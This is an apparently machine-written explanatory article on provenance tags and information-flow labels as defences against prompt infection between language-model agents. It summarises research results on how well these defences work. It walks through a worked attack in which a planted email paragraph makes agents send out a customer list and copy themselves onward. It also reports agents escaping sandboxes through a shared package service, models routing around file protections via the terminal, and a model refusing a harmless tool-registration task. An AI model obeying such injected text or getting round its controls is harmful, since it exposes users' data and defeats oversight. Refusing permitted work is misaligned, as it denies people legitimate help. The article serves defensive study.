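# Information-flow labels and provenance tags on messages between language-model agents

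## Messages between agents and the two kinds of label

Information-flow labels and provenance tags record where a piece of text came from as it moves between language-model agents. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it read inputs, call tools and send messages. Developers use these labels and tags mainly against attacks in which an outsider plants an instruction in an email or a web page, one agent reads it, and other agents that never saw the original carry it out. A provenance tag is part of the text the model reads, whereas the surrounding software stores and checks an information-flow label. This difference matters because a label or tag has little effect unless the model or the software acts on it.

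*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, describes agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models. It distinguishes planners, which break a user's task into steps, from actors, which carry out single steps by calling tools or generating text. One model can fill both roles. A multi-agent system divides the work among several specialised agents, which cooperate by exchanging messages. This gives an attacker more routes than a simple chatbot, which exposes only the path from the user's input to the model's output. A multi-agent system also exposes shared memory, tools and the links between components.

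### What a model reads

The software around a model is its scaffold, which some papers call a harness, frontend or framework. The scaffold builds the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The context begins with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the agent's job, followed by the user's request. The scaffold then adds the results of any tool calls, such as the body of a web page, and messages from other agents. Some scaffolds give every agent the complete message history (global messaging) and others pass on only part of it (local messaging), in the terms of Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024). Scaffolds for long-running agents also load memory files and scheduled task lists. Hostile text that an agent once saved can re-enter its context this way long after the first exposure (Zha and Wang, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, 2026).

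The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, even if the scaffold stored the pieces in separate variables and recorded exactly where each came from. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, and models follow them only through a learned tendency that an attacker can work against.

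Older kinds of software separate instructions from data more strictly than language models do. A processor can treat a region of memory as writable or executable but not both at once, so that outside data does not run as code. Prepared statements similarly keep a database query separate from the values a user types in. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities draw this comparison in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) and find no equivalent for language models. Persistent attackers have repeatedly bypassed both delimiters and the training that teaches models to respect them. The researchers conjecture that attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data separate. They offer no proof, and they list a precise definition of "separating instructions from data" among the open problems.

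A flat rule against obeying anything found in data would also make agents much less useful, because it would stop them from doing what an unfamiliar service's documentation describes or following a link they have just found.

A prompt injection is text, placed in the data an agent reads, that the model obeys as if it were an instruction. Kim and colleagues call it indirect when the attacker has no access to the agent and only plants the text where the agent will look. A prompt infection is a prompt injection that also makes each agent it captures pass the text on to other agents. Lee and Tiwari, who introduced the term, divide such a text into four parts: an override of the agent's original instructions, an assignment of tasks to agents according to their roles and tools, a running note that collects data along the way, and a request to copy the whole text onward.

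Their paper followed related attacks published earlier in 2024. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented a worm that, according to Lee and Tiwari, took over one user's agent and spread malicious prompts to other users through channels such as email. Xiangming Gu and colleagues used a single doctored image to attack agents that process images, though Lee and Tiwari do not count that attack as self-replicating.

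### Three agents and one email

Suppose a small company runs three agents, called the reader, the planner and the sender. The reader opens email from outside and writes summaries. The planner receives the summaries, can look things up in the company's files, and decides what to do. The sender has the mail tool and is the only agent that can write to the outside world. An employee types a request to go through the new mail and deal with whatever is urgent.

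One of the emails, from an outsider, begins with an ordinary question about an invoice. Below the question, the outsider has added a paragraph asking any automated system that handles the message to send the customer list to an outside address and to include the paragraph in full in every summary, plan or reply about the email. Without labels, the text can travel as follows.

1. The scaffold places the email in the reader's context. The reader's model takes the paragraph for an instruction and reproduces it in the summary.
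2. The scaffold delivers the summary to the planner. The paragraph now appears inside a message from the reader, and the outsider's name may have dropped out altogether.
3. The planner's model treats the paragraph as part of the job. It fetches the customer list and writes a plan for the sender that contains the list, the address and the paragraph.
4. The sender's model receives a plan from the planner, which is where its work normally comes from, and calls the mail tool.
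5. The outgoing mail carries the paragraph as well, so any recipient whose own agents read email can be the next to catch it.

Each agent used only the tools the company had given it, and the outsider never had any contact with the planner or the sender. Keeping the agent that reads strangers' mail away from the mail tool fails as a precaution here because the outsider's text passes from one agent to another inside a routine message. Lee and Tiwari built a similar chain, in which a web reader passes the text to a database manager, which passes it to a coding agent that can send data out.

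Zha and Wang conclude that if a language model chooses the next action, the harm starts when it reads hostile text, because reading the text already alters the model. Security engineers usually worry about who can write to a system and treat reading as a matter of secrecy. In the example, the damage begins at step 1, before any agent has changed or sent anything.

Under local messaging, the chain breaks if even one agent ignores the paragraph, as Lee and Tiwari observe. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and they define that goal separately for each study. Lee and Tiwari count a data theft only when three agents with different roles have all been compromised and the last has written code to send the data away. Counting every copied paragraph as a success would give a higher rate for the same system.

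### Tags that models read, labels that software checks

At step 1, the scaffold had just fetched the email from an outside mailbox, so it had information about the email's origin. By step 2, that information was lost because nothing kept it attached to the text.

A provenance tag consists of words or symbols in the context that tell the model where a piece of text came from. For example, the scaffold might put a line before a summary stating that the reader agent wrote it and that it draws on outside email. An information-flow label is metadata that the scaffold stores and checks outside the context. For example, the scaffold might hold the summary in a record with a field set to "untrusted". The model need not see that field, and no wording in the email can alter it as long as the scaffold stores it out of the model's reach.

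The two kinds of information-flow label are integrity labels, which record how far the scaffold trusts the origin of the data, and confidentiality labels, which record who may receive the data. An attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS, one of eleven cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, involved both integrity and confidentiality. A hostile document or website got instructions into the app's Memories feature, which stores a user's preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the web address of an invisible image. An integrity check on what enters Memories would have kept the instructions out, and a confidentiality check on outgoing requests would have stopped the app from sending the conversations.

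For a provenance tag to have any effect, it must reach the context of the agent that is about to act. In the example, that means it must reach the planner or the sender, not only the reader. The outsider must be unable to fake a more favourable tag, and the model must behave differently because of the tag, which is not guaranteed. Lee and Tiwari found that a tag with the sending agent's name, used alone, lowered the attack success rate by only 5%.

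An information-flow label requires nothing of the model, but the scaffold has to do three things correctly. It has to attach the right label at the source, where labelled data enters the system, which in the example is when the reader's mailbox delivers the email. It has to keep the label attached when a model turns the email into a summary and the summary into a plan. It also has to check the label at the sink, where the data could do harm, which here is the sender's mail tool. If all of this works, the customer list stays where it is even if the outsider fools all three models.

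The label also depends on mediation, meaning that every message and tool call passes through the component that checks labels. In 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes found that they shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate and to make internet requests that their own sandboxes blocked, and they went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A label check on the official message channel would not have caught any of that traffic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes the incident as a failure of mediation and of other principles.

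Some designs use a second language model to do the check. That model runs in the scaffold, but its output is still a prediction that hostile text can influence, so these designs share the weakness of provenance tags. The guarantee comes from a fixed rule that ordinary code evaluates the same way every time.

### The classical models

Computer scientists worked out the theory of such rules in the 1970s, mostly with military secrets in mind. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the general form. Every object that holds information, whether a file, a program variable or a user, has a security class. A flow relation, written A → B, holds when information of class A may move into class B. A combining operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything a program computes from several inputs. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and writes it to object b, security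 requires that

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

A system is secure when no sequence of operations can produce a flow that violates the flow relation. Denning showed that, under assumptions any practical system meets, the classes form a lattice, in which every two classes have a join, the lowest class into which both may flow. In her example of a system holding medical, financial and criminal records, a document that combines medical and financial information may go only into objects marked for both. The flow relation is also transitive, so a sequence of steps is secure if each step is. It is therefore enough to check the email at every hop between the three agents, without reconstructing its whole path.

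Denning also dealt with information flows that don't copy any data. If b starts out nonzero and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. The planner can produce the same kind of flow when it reads an email and then chooses between two stock replies. Neither reply contains any text from the email, but the outsider who wrote the email has influenced which one the planner sends.

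Bell and LaPadula (1973) had begun with secrecy in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the MITRE Corporation that aimed to define "security" and "compromise" precisely. Their model has two main rules. A program may read only information at or below its own level, and it may write only to places at or above the level of what it reads. The writing rule, known as the star property, stops a program that can legitimately open a secret file from copying the contents into a public one. In Denning's notation, a program p may read a only if a → p and may write b only if p → b, so a → b. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats Denning's axioms as the theoretical foundation for models of this type.

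The Biba model, from the same decade, reverses the rules to protect integrity. In its strict version, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and may alter only objects no more trustworthy than itself. A planner under that rule could not open the reader's summary. A milder version, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. This suits an agent that must open mail from strangers, but the level can only fall, as Biba recognised at the time, so a program can lose access to objects it needs and regain it only by being restarted. A third version checks only writing and leaves each program to judge what it reads, roughly as a model must when it has only a provenance tag.

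Taint tracking brought the same idea to programs as they run. Taint is the mark that untrusted or secret data leaves on everything derived from it. Newsome and Song (2005), in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*, proposed the method as a defense against internet worms such as CodeRed and Slammer, which could compromise hundreds of thousands of machines within hours or even minutes. Their tool, TaintCheck, rewrote a program's machine code as it ran, so it needed no source code. Newsome and Song reported no false positives in the programs they tested. Jana's lecture slides, *Taint tracking*, divide TaintCheck into parts that mark data at the source, spread the mark, and check for it at the sink. Spreading the mark is harder for agents because a machine instruction has a few known inputs, while a language model draws on its whole context,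 so the safe assumption is that every input may have shaped the output.

Secrecy and integrity are independent, and Denning notes that lattices can be combined by multiplication. With two classes for each, the product has four members, which the company in the example might fill as follows.

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | The company's published price list. It may go to any agent and into outgoing mail, and agents may act on it. | The customer list. Agents may act on it, but it must stay inside the company. |
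| **Untrusted** | A stranger's newsletter. It may go to anyone, but it must not determine what the mail tool does. | A supplier's private email with its bank details. It must stay inside the company, and it must not determine what the mail tool does. |

Trusted public data may flow into any of the other three cells, but untrusted secret data may not leave its cell. The outsider's email counts as untrusted and public. By step 3, the planner's context contains material from that email, passed on in the summary, and the customer list, which is trusted and secret. The join of the two is untrusted and secret, so the plan is too, whether or not the paragraph misled the model. A scaffold that applied Denning's condition at the mail tool would stop the theft at step 4.

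It would also stop the planner from answering the invoice question, because that reply also comes from a context containing a stranger's words. This is label creep, the build-up of restrictive labels until nearly everything counts as untrusted or secret. Working systems relieve it with two deliberate steps. Endorsement raises the trust of data, as when an employee reads the draft reply and approves it. Declassification lowers its secrecy, as when the company decides that a customer may see the balance of their own account. Attackers can exploit both steps, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes authorising such exceptions securely as a longstanding challenge. A digital signature on a message can help, but it proves only who wrote the message, and the writer may have copied the harmful paragraph from elsewhere.

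## Tags that name the sending agent, and their effect on prompt infection

The simplest provenance tag is the name of the agent that sent the message. The scaffold delivers the message, so it can attach that name without guesswork. Lee and Tiwari tested this tag in their October 2024 paper on prompt infection and called it LLM Tagging. They thought the idea might seem obvious but knew of no earlier work that explicitly addressed or justified it. A version of the paper with Brando Miranda as third author later appeared in the workshop proceedings of ESORICS 2025, a European computer security conference.

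### The chain experiments

Lee and Tiwari arranged their agents in a fixed line. The first agent read outside content containing a planted attack, and each later agent worked from the messages of the agents before it. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on 360 pairs, each combining one of 120 user instructions with an attack. Only some of the attacks asked each agent to pass the whole text on.

The experiments tested the chain with both global messaging, where agents see the full message history, and local messaging, where they see only part of it. Under global messaging, a passage that one agent copies stays visible to all later agents, even if an agent in between ignores it. The self-replicating attacks did better than the others in most scenarios.

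Lee and Tiwari report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of the self-replicating attacks and 54% of the others, while GPT-3.5 ignored 9% and 20%. These percentages come from an analysis of why attacks failed, so they may be shares of the failed attempts rather than of all attempts. If GPT-4o had ignored two thirds of all attempts, it would be hard to see how several of the defences tested later in the paper could let nearly all attacks through, unless those tests used GPT-3.5.

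GPT-3.5 more often failed by doing nothing, running into an error or passing on a garbled copy of the injected text. When an attack on GPT-4o succeeded, the model copied the text more exactly and carried out the malicious task more reliably. A more capable model is therefore not automatically safer in a chain of agents, because it is harder to compromise but does more damage once compromised.

### Sender names alone and in combination

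LLM Tagging puts the sending agent's name and a colon before each response to show the next agent that the text comes from another agent and not from the user. In the three-agent company, the planner would see the reader's name followed by the summary, with the outsider's paragraph still inside it. The tag would be accurate, but it would omit the most important fact, that the reader was relaying an outsider's words.

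Lee and Tiwari compared the tag with five existing defences designed to protect a single agent from hostile text in tool results. They adapted all five to messages between agents. Like the tag, these defences change only the model's input, so developers can use them with commercial models whose parameters they can't access.

| Defence | What the scaffold does | Attacks that succeed, defence alone | Attacks that succeed, with sender's name |
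|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Inserts a special symbol that sets agents' text apart from the user's | 0% at first, 76% after a change to the attack | 0% |
| Instruction defence | Adds an instruction never to modify the user's instructions | At least 76% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Puts the user's instructions around the earlier agents' responses | Nearly all | 16% |
| Delimiting | Wraps text that comes from neither the developer nor the user in explicit boundary marks | Nearly all | At least 16% |
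| Random sequence enclosure | Wraps the user's prompt in a random string | At least 76% | At least 16% |

The "at least" entries follow from the paper's rankings. Lee and Tiwari call marking the most promising single defence, at 76%, so no other defence can have gone below that alone. They rank the sandwich with tagging as the third-best combination, so the combinations with delimiting and random sequences cannot have gone below 16%.

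The 5% reduction from tagging alone could mean five percentage points or a twentieth of the undefended rate. The two are probably almost equal, because two of the other defences let nearly all attacks through, which suggests that the undefended rate was close to 100%. Lee and Tiwari found the weak result understandable, since ordinary prompt injections succeed even when the model has been told that it is reading, for example, the latest email.

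The combinations did far better than the separate results would predict. If tagging removed a twentieth of the attacks that got past marking, about 72% would still succeed (0.76 × 0.95), but Lee and Tiwari measured 0%. Tagging and marking may work well together because the symbol shows the model how far the other agent's text extends, and the name shows whose text it is. The instruction defence may also gain from the tag, because a rule that protects the user's instructions is easier to follow when the model can tell which text is not the user's. The paper contains no experiment that isolates these effects, so both explanations are guesses.

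### What the 2024 results support

The rates may also be low because nobody tried hard to beat the combinations. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand. After marking alone had stopped every attack, they reworked the infection text so that the marking symbol no longer stood out, and the success rate rose from 0% to 76%. The combination of marking and tagging presumably faced this reworked text, which counts in its favour. But they describe no attack altered to defeat the symbol and the sender's name together, or the instruction defence and tagging together.

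The 0% for marking with tagging therefore resembles the 0% that marking achieved alone before anyone adapted the attack. Lee and Tiwari warn that algorithmically generated prompts can get past defences of this kind and that LLM Tagging needs stronger countermeasures alongside it. They fully tested only OpenAI's models. Preliminary runs on Anthropic's Claude showed similar vulnerabilities, but the cost of computation kept them from finishing those tests.

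The paper reports average rates for the defences without the number of attempts behind each one, and it doesn't measure how well the agents did ordinary work with the defences switched on. The second omission matters particularly for tags that name the sending agent, because agents in a multi-agent system are supposed to act on one another's messages. In the example company, the sender gets its legitimate work from the planner, so a model that learned to disregard anything bearing another agent's name would stop the company's correspondence as well as the attack.

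Later accounts sometimes leave these conditions out. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) credits the approach with significantly reducing the risk that prompt injection spreads between agents, which is fair only when the tag is combined with marking or with the instruction defence.

### Written rules about provenance

A developer can also give an agent plain-language rules for handling text from outside. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how well such rules work against a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active instances. Each OpenClaw agent keeps text files that describe its personality and working procedures, and the scaffold loads them into the system prompt at the start of every session. The attack tries to get an agent to write the attacker's text into these files. The researchers ran it on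 their own isolated machines.

An attack counted as successful only if the text reached the victim's configuration file, the planted task ran after a restart, and the victim then passed the text on during a routine conversation. The attack could arrive through a web page, a "skill" (an add-on package from a public marketplace) or a direct message from an infected agent in a shared channel. Across 2,250 trials with five models and no added defence, 63% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

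For the defence tests, Zhang and colleagues took security wording that OpenClaw users had published and arranged it in three levels. Level 1 covers general caution, such as checking with the owner before acting externally and never running commands from untrusted content. Level 2 adds a provenance boundary, under which web pages, emails, documents and other users' messages are data and never instructions. Level 3 also forbids the agent from changing its own files because of a channel message, a fetched page or a skill's setup steps.

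| Route of the attack | No rules | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill package | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Each level had 180 trials, divided equally among the three routes and across four of the models. The column without rules reuses the much larger set of earlier trials for the same four models. With 180 trials per level, chance can easily move the difference between two levels by several percentage points, so the step from 55% to 53% shows no measurable gain from the provenance boundary. The apparent harm in the skill row, 45 successes in 60 trials against 39 in 60, is also weak evidence. The fall to 37% at Level 3 is too large to put down to chance, but more than a third of the attacks still worked.

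Zhang and colleagues found a common pattern in the records of failed defences. The model read the protective rule and the attacker's text in the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed the attacker's text because it came as concrete numbered steps. The Level 2 boundary applies to text that arrives from outside. Once the agent has saved that text in its own configuration, it looks like the owner's writing, and the scaffold has no record of who wrote each line.

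The Level 2 wording gives the model a rule but adds nothing to the messages to help it identify where each piece of text came from, whereas LLM Tagging marks the origin without giving a rule for using it. In the 2024 experiments, combining an instruction with a tag reduced attack success to 3%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the AgentWorm results because the models, attacks and definitions of success differ.

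Few people use even the written rules. Zhang and colleagues scanned 393 published templates for OpenClaw's personality file and found no security directives in 216 of them (55%). They report in one place that fewer than five templates use the Level 3 rules, and in another that none protects the agent's configuration from changes requested by other agents. Either way, the share is below 2%.

OpenClaw also has a setting that confines tools, including file writes, to a disposable container. Turning it on reduced the attack success rate to zero for every model and route, because the attacker's text never reached the stored configuration file, whether or not the model recognised the attack.

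### Related tests on newer models

Researchers have since tested relatives of these defences on newer models, though often with a single agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a model uses tools. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time without a defence. Spotlighting, the family of techniques that includes marking and delimiting, lowered this to 53%, as did repeating the user's request, which resembles sandwiching. With Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, the rate was slightly higher with spotlighting (45%) than with no defence (41%). These small effects are in line with what Lee and Tiwari found for the same techniques used alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that attackers who adapt their text to the defence can also defeat sandwiching on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

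A written rule did more in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which one language model attacks another over several turns. The experiment added a paragraph to the defending model's instructions, telling it to follow the earlier, main task description whenever a later addition contradicted it. Across six scenarios and three defending models, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 (41%) to 70 of 270 (26%). A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

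The gain varied by scenario. In two scenarios where the attacker invented an authority to justify a change, successful attacks fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none. When the attacker hid instructions in meeting notes that the model had to process, successes fell only from 30 to 23 out of 45. In a scenario about leaking a secret from the session, they stayed at 18 out of 45. The paragraph seems to have helped most when the attack consisted of a claim about who had the right to give orders, and less when the instructions were inside the material that the model was working on.

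Success rates from 2024 may not carry over to current models. In one set of runs in *ChannelGuard* (2026), which tests defences for multi-agent systems, no attack succeeded against an undefended system that used GPT-5. AgentWorm's 40% to 84% shows that other 2026 systems were still easy to infect, at least with an attack written for their framework and allowed up to three attempts. Researchers would need stronger attacks to test whether tags help the GPT-5 system, because a tag can't lower a success rate that is already zero.

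Infected text can also fail to spread for reasons unrelated to tags. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, traced attacks stage by stage and found that replication stopped when an agent summarised what it had read before writing it to memory. A good summary of an email omits most of its wording, and may also omit the request to copy the text onward. Showing that a tag stopped an infection therefore requires a comparison run without the tag, since the summary might have stopped it anyway.

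The tests described so far mostly leave the tag intact. If an attacker can imitate the tag, its benefit may shrink or reverse, as *The Envelope Layer* (2026) found with forged labels.

### From a chain to a network

The figures for chains are of little use for predicting whether an infection will keep spreading, because each agent in a chain has only one recipient. If each hop succeeds independently with probability *p*, an infection captures a whole chain of *n* hops with probability *p*ⁿ. If each infected agent instead writes to *r* others, it infects *r* × *p* new agents on average. The infection tends to grow when *r* × *p* is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1.

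| Chance that a hop succeeds | All four hops of a chain succeed | New infections per agent, with three recipients | Average new infections in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66% | 2.7 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A defence that lowers the chance of a hop from 0.9 to 0.5 would look very effective in a test on a four-hop chain, where it cuts full captures from 66% to 6%. In the network with three recipients, the same defence only slows the infection. The infection tends to die out only when the chance of a hop is below one third.

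When each hop succeeds with probability 0.5, some outbreaks still die out early by chance. Let *q* be the probability that an outbreak starting from one agent dies out. For each recipient, either the hop fails (probability 0.5), or it succeeds and the new outbreak dies out later (probability 0.5 × *q*). One of these must happen for all three recipients, so *q* = (0.5 + 0.5*q*)³, and the smallest solution is about 0.24. Roughly three in four outbreaks would therefore keep growing until they ran short of uninfected agents. With a hop probability of 0.9, nearly all would.

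Real hops are not independent. Agents built on the same model read almost the same text, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, a text works either on every agent or on none. If its chance of working is 0.5, it captures the whole four-hop chain half the time, compared with 6% if the hops were independent.

Measured infection rates vary widely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 20-hop test of the email worm by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi. Success stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If 64% is the share of chains that survived all 20 hops, each hop succeeded about 98% of the time. At 90% per hop, only 12% of chains would have survived. Zhang and colleagues measured 96% per hop for the skill route, 86% for the web route and 74% for direct messages. Direct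 messages did worst because each model had to rewrite the text, which weakened the wording and turned a coordinator's order into a peer's suggestion.

The tagging results may also be weaker than they look, because the way Lee and Tiwari count a data theft suggests that their attack success rates may describe whole three-agent chains and not single hops. If the 16% for the sandwich with tagging covers three hops, each hop succeeds about 54% of the time, and an agent with three recipients would infect 1.6 others on average. The 3% for the instruction defence with tagging would correspond to 31% per hop and 0.9 new infections, just below the one per agent needed for growth. If the percentages describe single hops, both combinations would easily stop the spread in a network with three recipients per agent. An evaluation that reported the rate for each hop would show which reading is correct.

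For AgentWorm, Zhang and colleagues estimate 4.2 new infections per infected agent for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, assuming five peers per cycle of interaction. The 37% rate that remained under the Level 3 rules gives 1.85. Infected agents also stay infected, because the text sits in a file that loads at every restart. An agent that infects fewer than one peer per cycle can therefore still start a growing outbreak if nobody cleans it up, since it tries again in the next cycle.

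Zhang and colleagues project that in a population of 40,000 agents, with operators cleaning 5% of infected agents each cycle, between 95% and 97% of agents would be infected at any time. Cleaning half of them each cycle would lower this to between 37% and 58%. These figures come from a model that assumes every agent has the same number of peers and is equally easy to infect. They expect slower spread in practice, because human messages dilute the attack and people may notice it.

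Lee and Tiwari observed infection spreading through a small simulated society of agents that talked to one another in changing pairs. They infected one agent at the start. The infection reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in groups of 10, and by turn 6.3 in groups of 20. Their percentages for larger groups imply about 7 turns for 30 agents and 11 for 50. Growth was close to exponential at first and slowed as uninfected agents ran out.

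The spread depended on the agents' memory. A model rated each memory for importance, and highly rated memories were more likely to return to the context later. Lee and Tiwari added a line to the infection text that asked any model rating it for the highest score. This raised GPT-4o's average rating from 1.94 to 10 out of 10, and GPT-3.5's from 1.00 to 9.84. Without the line, the infection died out after three turns.

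They report no test of LLM Tagging or any other defence in this simulated society, although spread matters most there. Success in the chain would be poor evidence for success in the society. In the chain, the tag separates other agents' text from a user's instructions, but the society's ordinary conversation consists of messages between agents, so a sender's name would appear on harmless and infected messages alike.

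## Label wording, forged labels and the receiving agent's memory

A sender's name gives the receiving model no guidance on how far to trust a message. Yuelin Han's *The Envelope Layer* compares two wordings that differ in whether they give this guidance. Han calls them labels, but they are provenance tags, since they are words in the context and only the model acts on them. The experiments also test what happens when an attacker adds a false claim about a message's origin, and when the receiving agent remembers an earlier request of the same kind.

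### The attack and the two labels

The messages travel over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent send a task to another and receive the result. A2A carries the sender's identity in the header of the web request, not in the message, so the receiving scaffold has to write any statement of origin into the context. In Han's tests, an attacking agent with valid credentials asks the target to install a small tool and then to run it. The running tool opens a direct connection to the attacker, who uses it to steal a decoy file without needing the target agent any further.

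Han attacked three scaffolds: OpenClaw, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and Hermes Agent. Each ran with five models from Chinese developers: Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K2.7 Code, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main experiment combined two labels with two versions of the attack, one with the false claim of origin and one without it. Han ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each of the 15 pairs of scaffold and model, for 1,200 runs in total.

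The weak label is a single line naming A2A as the channel. The strong label names the sending agent, describes the message as untrusted external input, and adds a rule for handling it, a warning against following embedded instructions or disclosing secrets. A paragraph in the system prompt repeats the warning.

Han took the strong label from Hermes, which already adds it to A2A messages. Han had earlier run 900 attacks on the same scaffolds and models (*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, 2026). Attackers obtained the decoy file in 12% of runs on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. Judging by the logs of what each model had read, the label was one reason for the gap.

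The three scaffolds' labels still differ in one detail, how they identify the sender. Hermes inserts the sender's real identity. The other two do not pass it to the part of the system that builds the context, so Han used a fixed placeholder, "user" on OpenClaw and "remote-agent" on Claude Code.

### Four outcomes instead of one success rate

Han sorted the 1,200 runs into four outcomes. The model refused in 51% and carried out only part of the attack in 1%. In 20% the model complied, but a control in the scaffold, such as a restriction on editing sensitive files, stopped the attack. In the remaining 28% the attacker obtained the file, an outcome Han calls penetration.

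An ordinary attack success rate counts only attacks that get through, so a model that refuses and a scaffold that blocks a compliant model get the same score. In one combination from the earlier paper, Kimi K2.7 Code went along with the attack in every run on OpenClaw, and OpenClaw's controls stopped it every time. The success rate was 0%, but a developer who credited the model and loosened the controls would have lost the only working defence. Han also found that after a control stopped a model, the model often tried another route to the same result, such as writing a file through the terminal when the file tool blocked the write.

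A label can act only on the model, so the most direct measure of its effect is the share of runs with any outcome other than refusal, which Han calls the semantic breach rate.

A language model classified most of the runs. It judged each of the 1,200 runs twice, and a person decided the 91 where the two verdicts differed. The same model also drove the attacking agent, and two verdicts from one model can share an error. In the earlier paper, Han had checked the model against human verdicts on 90 runs. It agreed with them about 94% of the time and identified every penetration. Errors on that scale could hide a difference of a few percentage points but could not create the large gaps between labels.

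### What the wording changed

Every condition in the main experiment included a label, so Han did 200 more runs without one on OpenClaw and Claude Code. Each percentage below comes from 100 runs, all without the false claim of origin.

| Scaffold | Measure | No label | Weak label | Strong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Model failed to refuse | 84% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenClaw | Attacker obtained the file | 73% | 49% | 18% |
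| Claude Code | Model failed to refuse | 74% | 42% | 13% |
| Claude Code | Attacker obtained the file | 68% | 32% | 2% |

The strong label lowered the breach rate by 56 percentage points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The weak label lowered it about a quarter as much on OpenClaw and about half as much on Claude Code. On Hermes, which has no measurement without a label, the breach rate was 72% with the weak label and 34% with the strong one.

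The model mattered as much as the wording. Across the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max refused every attack with the strong label, whereas MiniMax-M3 failed to refuse in 53% of runs and Kimi K2.7 Code in 62%. A developer who adds the label and then switches to a cheaper model could lose most of the protection, even with the same prompt.

The comparison with the no-label condition is less reliable than the table suggests, because Han did not run the three conditions on the same days. Without the new labels, OpenClaw's penetration rate rose from 35% in the earlier paper to 73% when Han repeated the same attack, with no deliberate change to the label. Han lists unannounced model updates, a changed output-length limit for one model, and the composition of the older figures as possible causes. The two papers also disagree about whether OpenClaw normally labels the channel, since the earlier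 one describes a line that OpenClaw itself adds to state that a message arrived over A2A, and the later one describes no such label.

To separate the label's effect from the date's, Han ran 120 more attacks in one day, with no label or the weak label in random order. With the weak label, the breach rate fell as expected, from 87% to 77% on OpenClaw and from 73% to 57% on Claude Code. But with 30 runs per condition on each scaffold, neither drop was large enough to rule out chance, so the weak label may do little. Han did not test the strong label this way.

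Two other results make it likely that the strong label's effect is real, though its size is uncertain. When the attacker made no false claim, the strong label beat the weak one on all three scaffolds and with all five models. In the earlier paper, Han replaced Hermes's strong label with neutral wording, and the penetration rate rose from 0% to 60% in 20 runs. Han ran this test on the model and attack where Hermes had differed most from the other scaffolds, so the effect is probably smaller elsewhere.

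A single word of labelling can change how a model uses the text after it. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that placed a misleading answer next to a question and varied only the word in front of that answer. In a test with short answers, the model adopted the misleading answer 76% of the time after "Reference:", 53% after "Instruction:", 5% after "Example:" and 15% with no label. A badly chosen tag can therefore make a model more likely to rely on a text than if the text had no tag.

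### The cost to ordinary work

A label that made a model refuse everything would also do well in attack tests. Han checked for this with 480 runs of harmless tasks sent over A2A, comparing the strong label with no label on OpenClaw and Claude Code. One task was to read a public notes file and summarize it. The other was to register a simple calculator as a new tool, which resembles the attack because both ask the agent to add a tool to its configuration.

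On OpenClaw, all 240 runs succeeded with or without the label. The label's only visible drawback there was that it delayed the reading task by less than 20 seconds. On Claude Code, the results depended on the model.

| Model on Claude Code | Reading task, no label | Reading task, strong label | Calculator task, no label | Calculator task, strong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 95% | 15% |
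| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GLM-5.3 refused the calculator in all 20 runs with the strong label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually tried to register it, but stopped when Claude Code's protection for sensitive files blocked the edit. MiniMax-M3 completed every run, in several cases by using the command line to get around the same protection.

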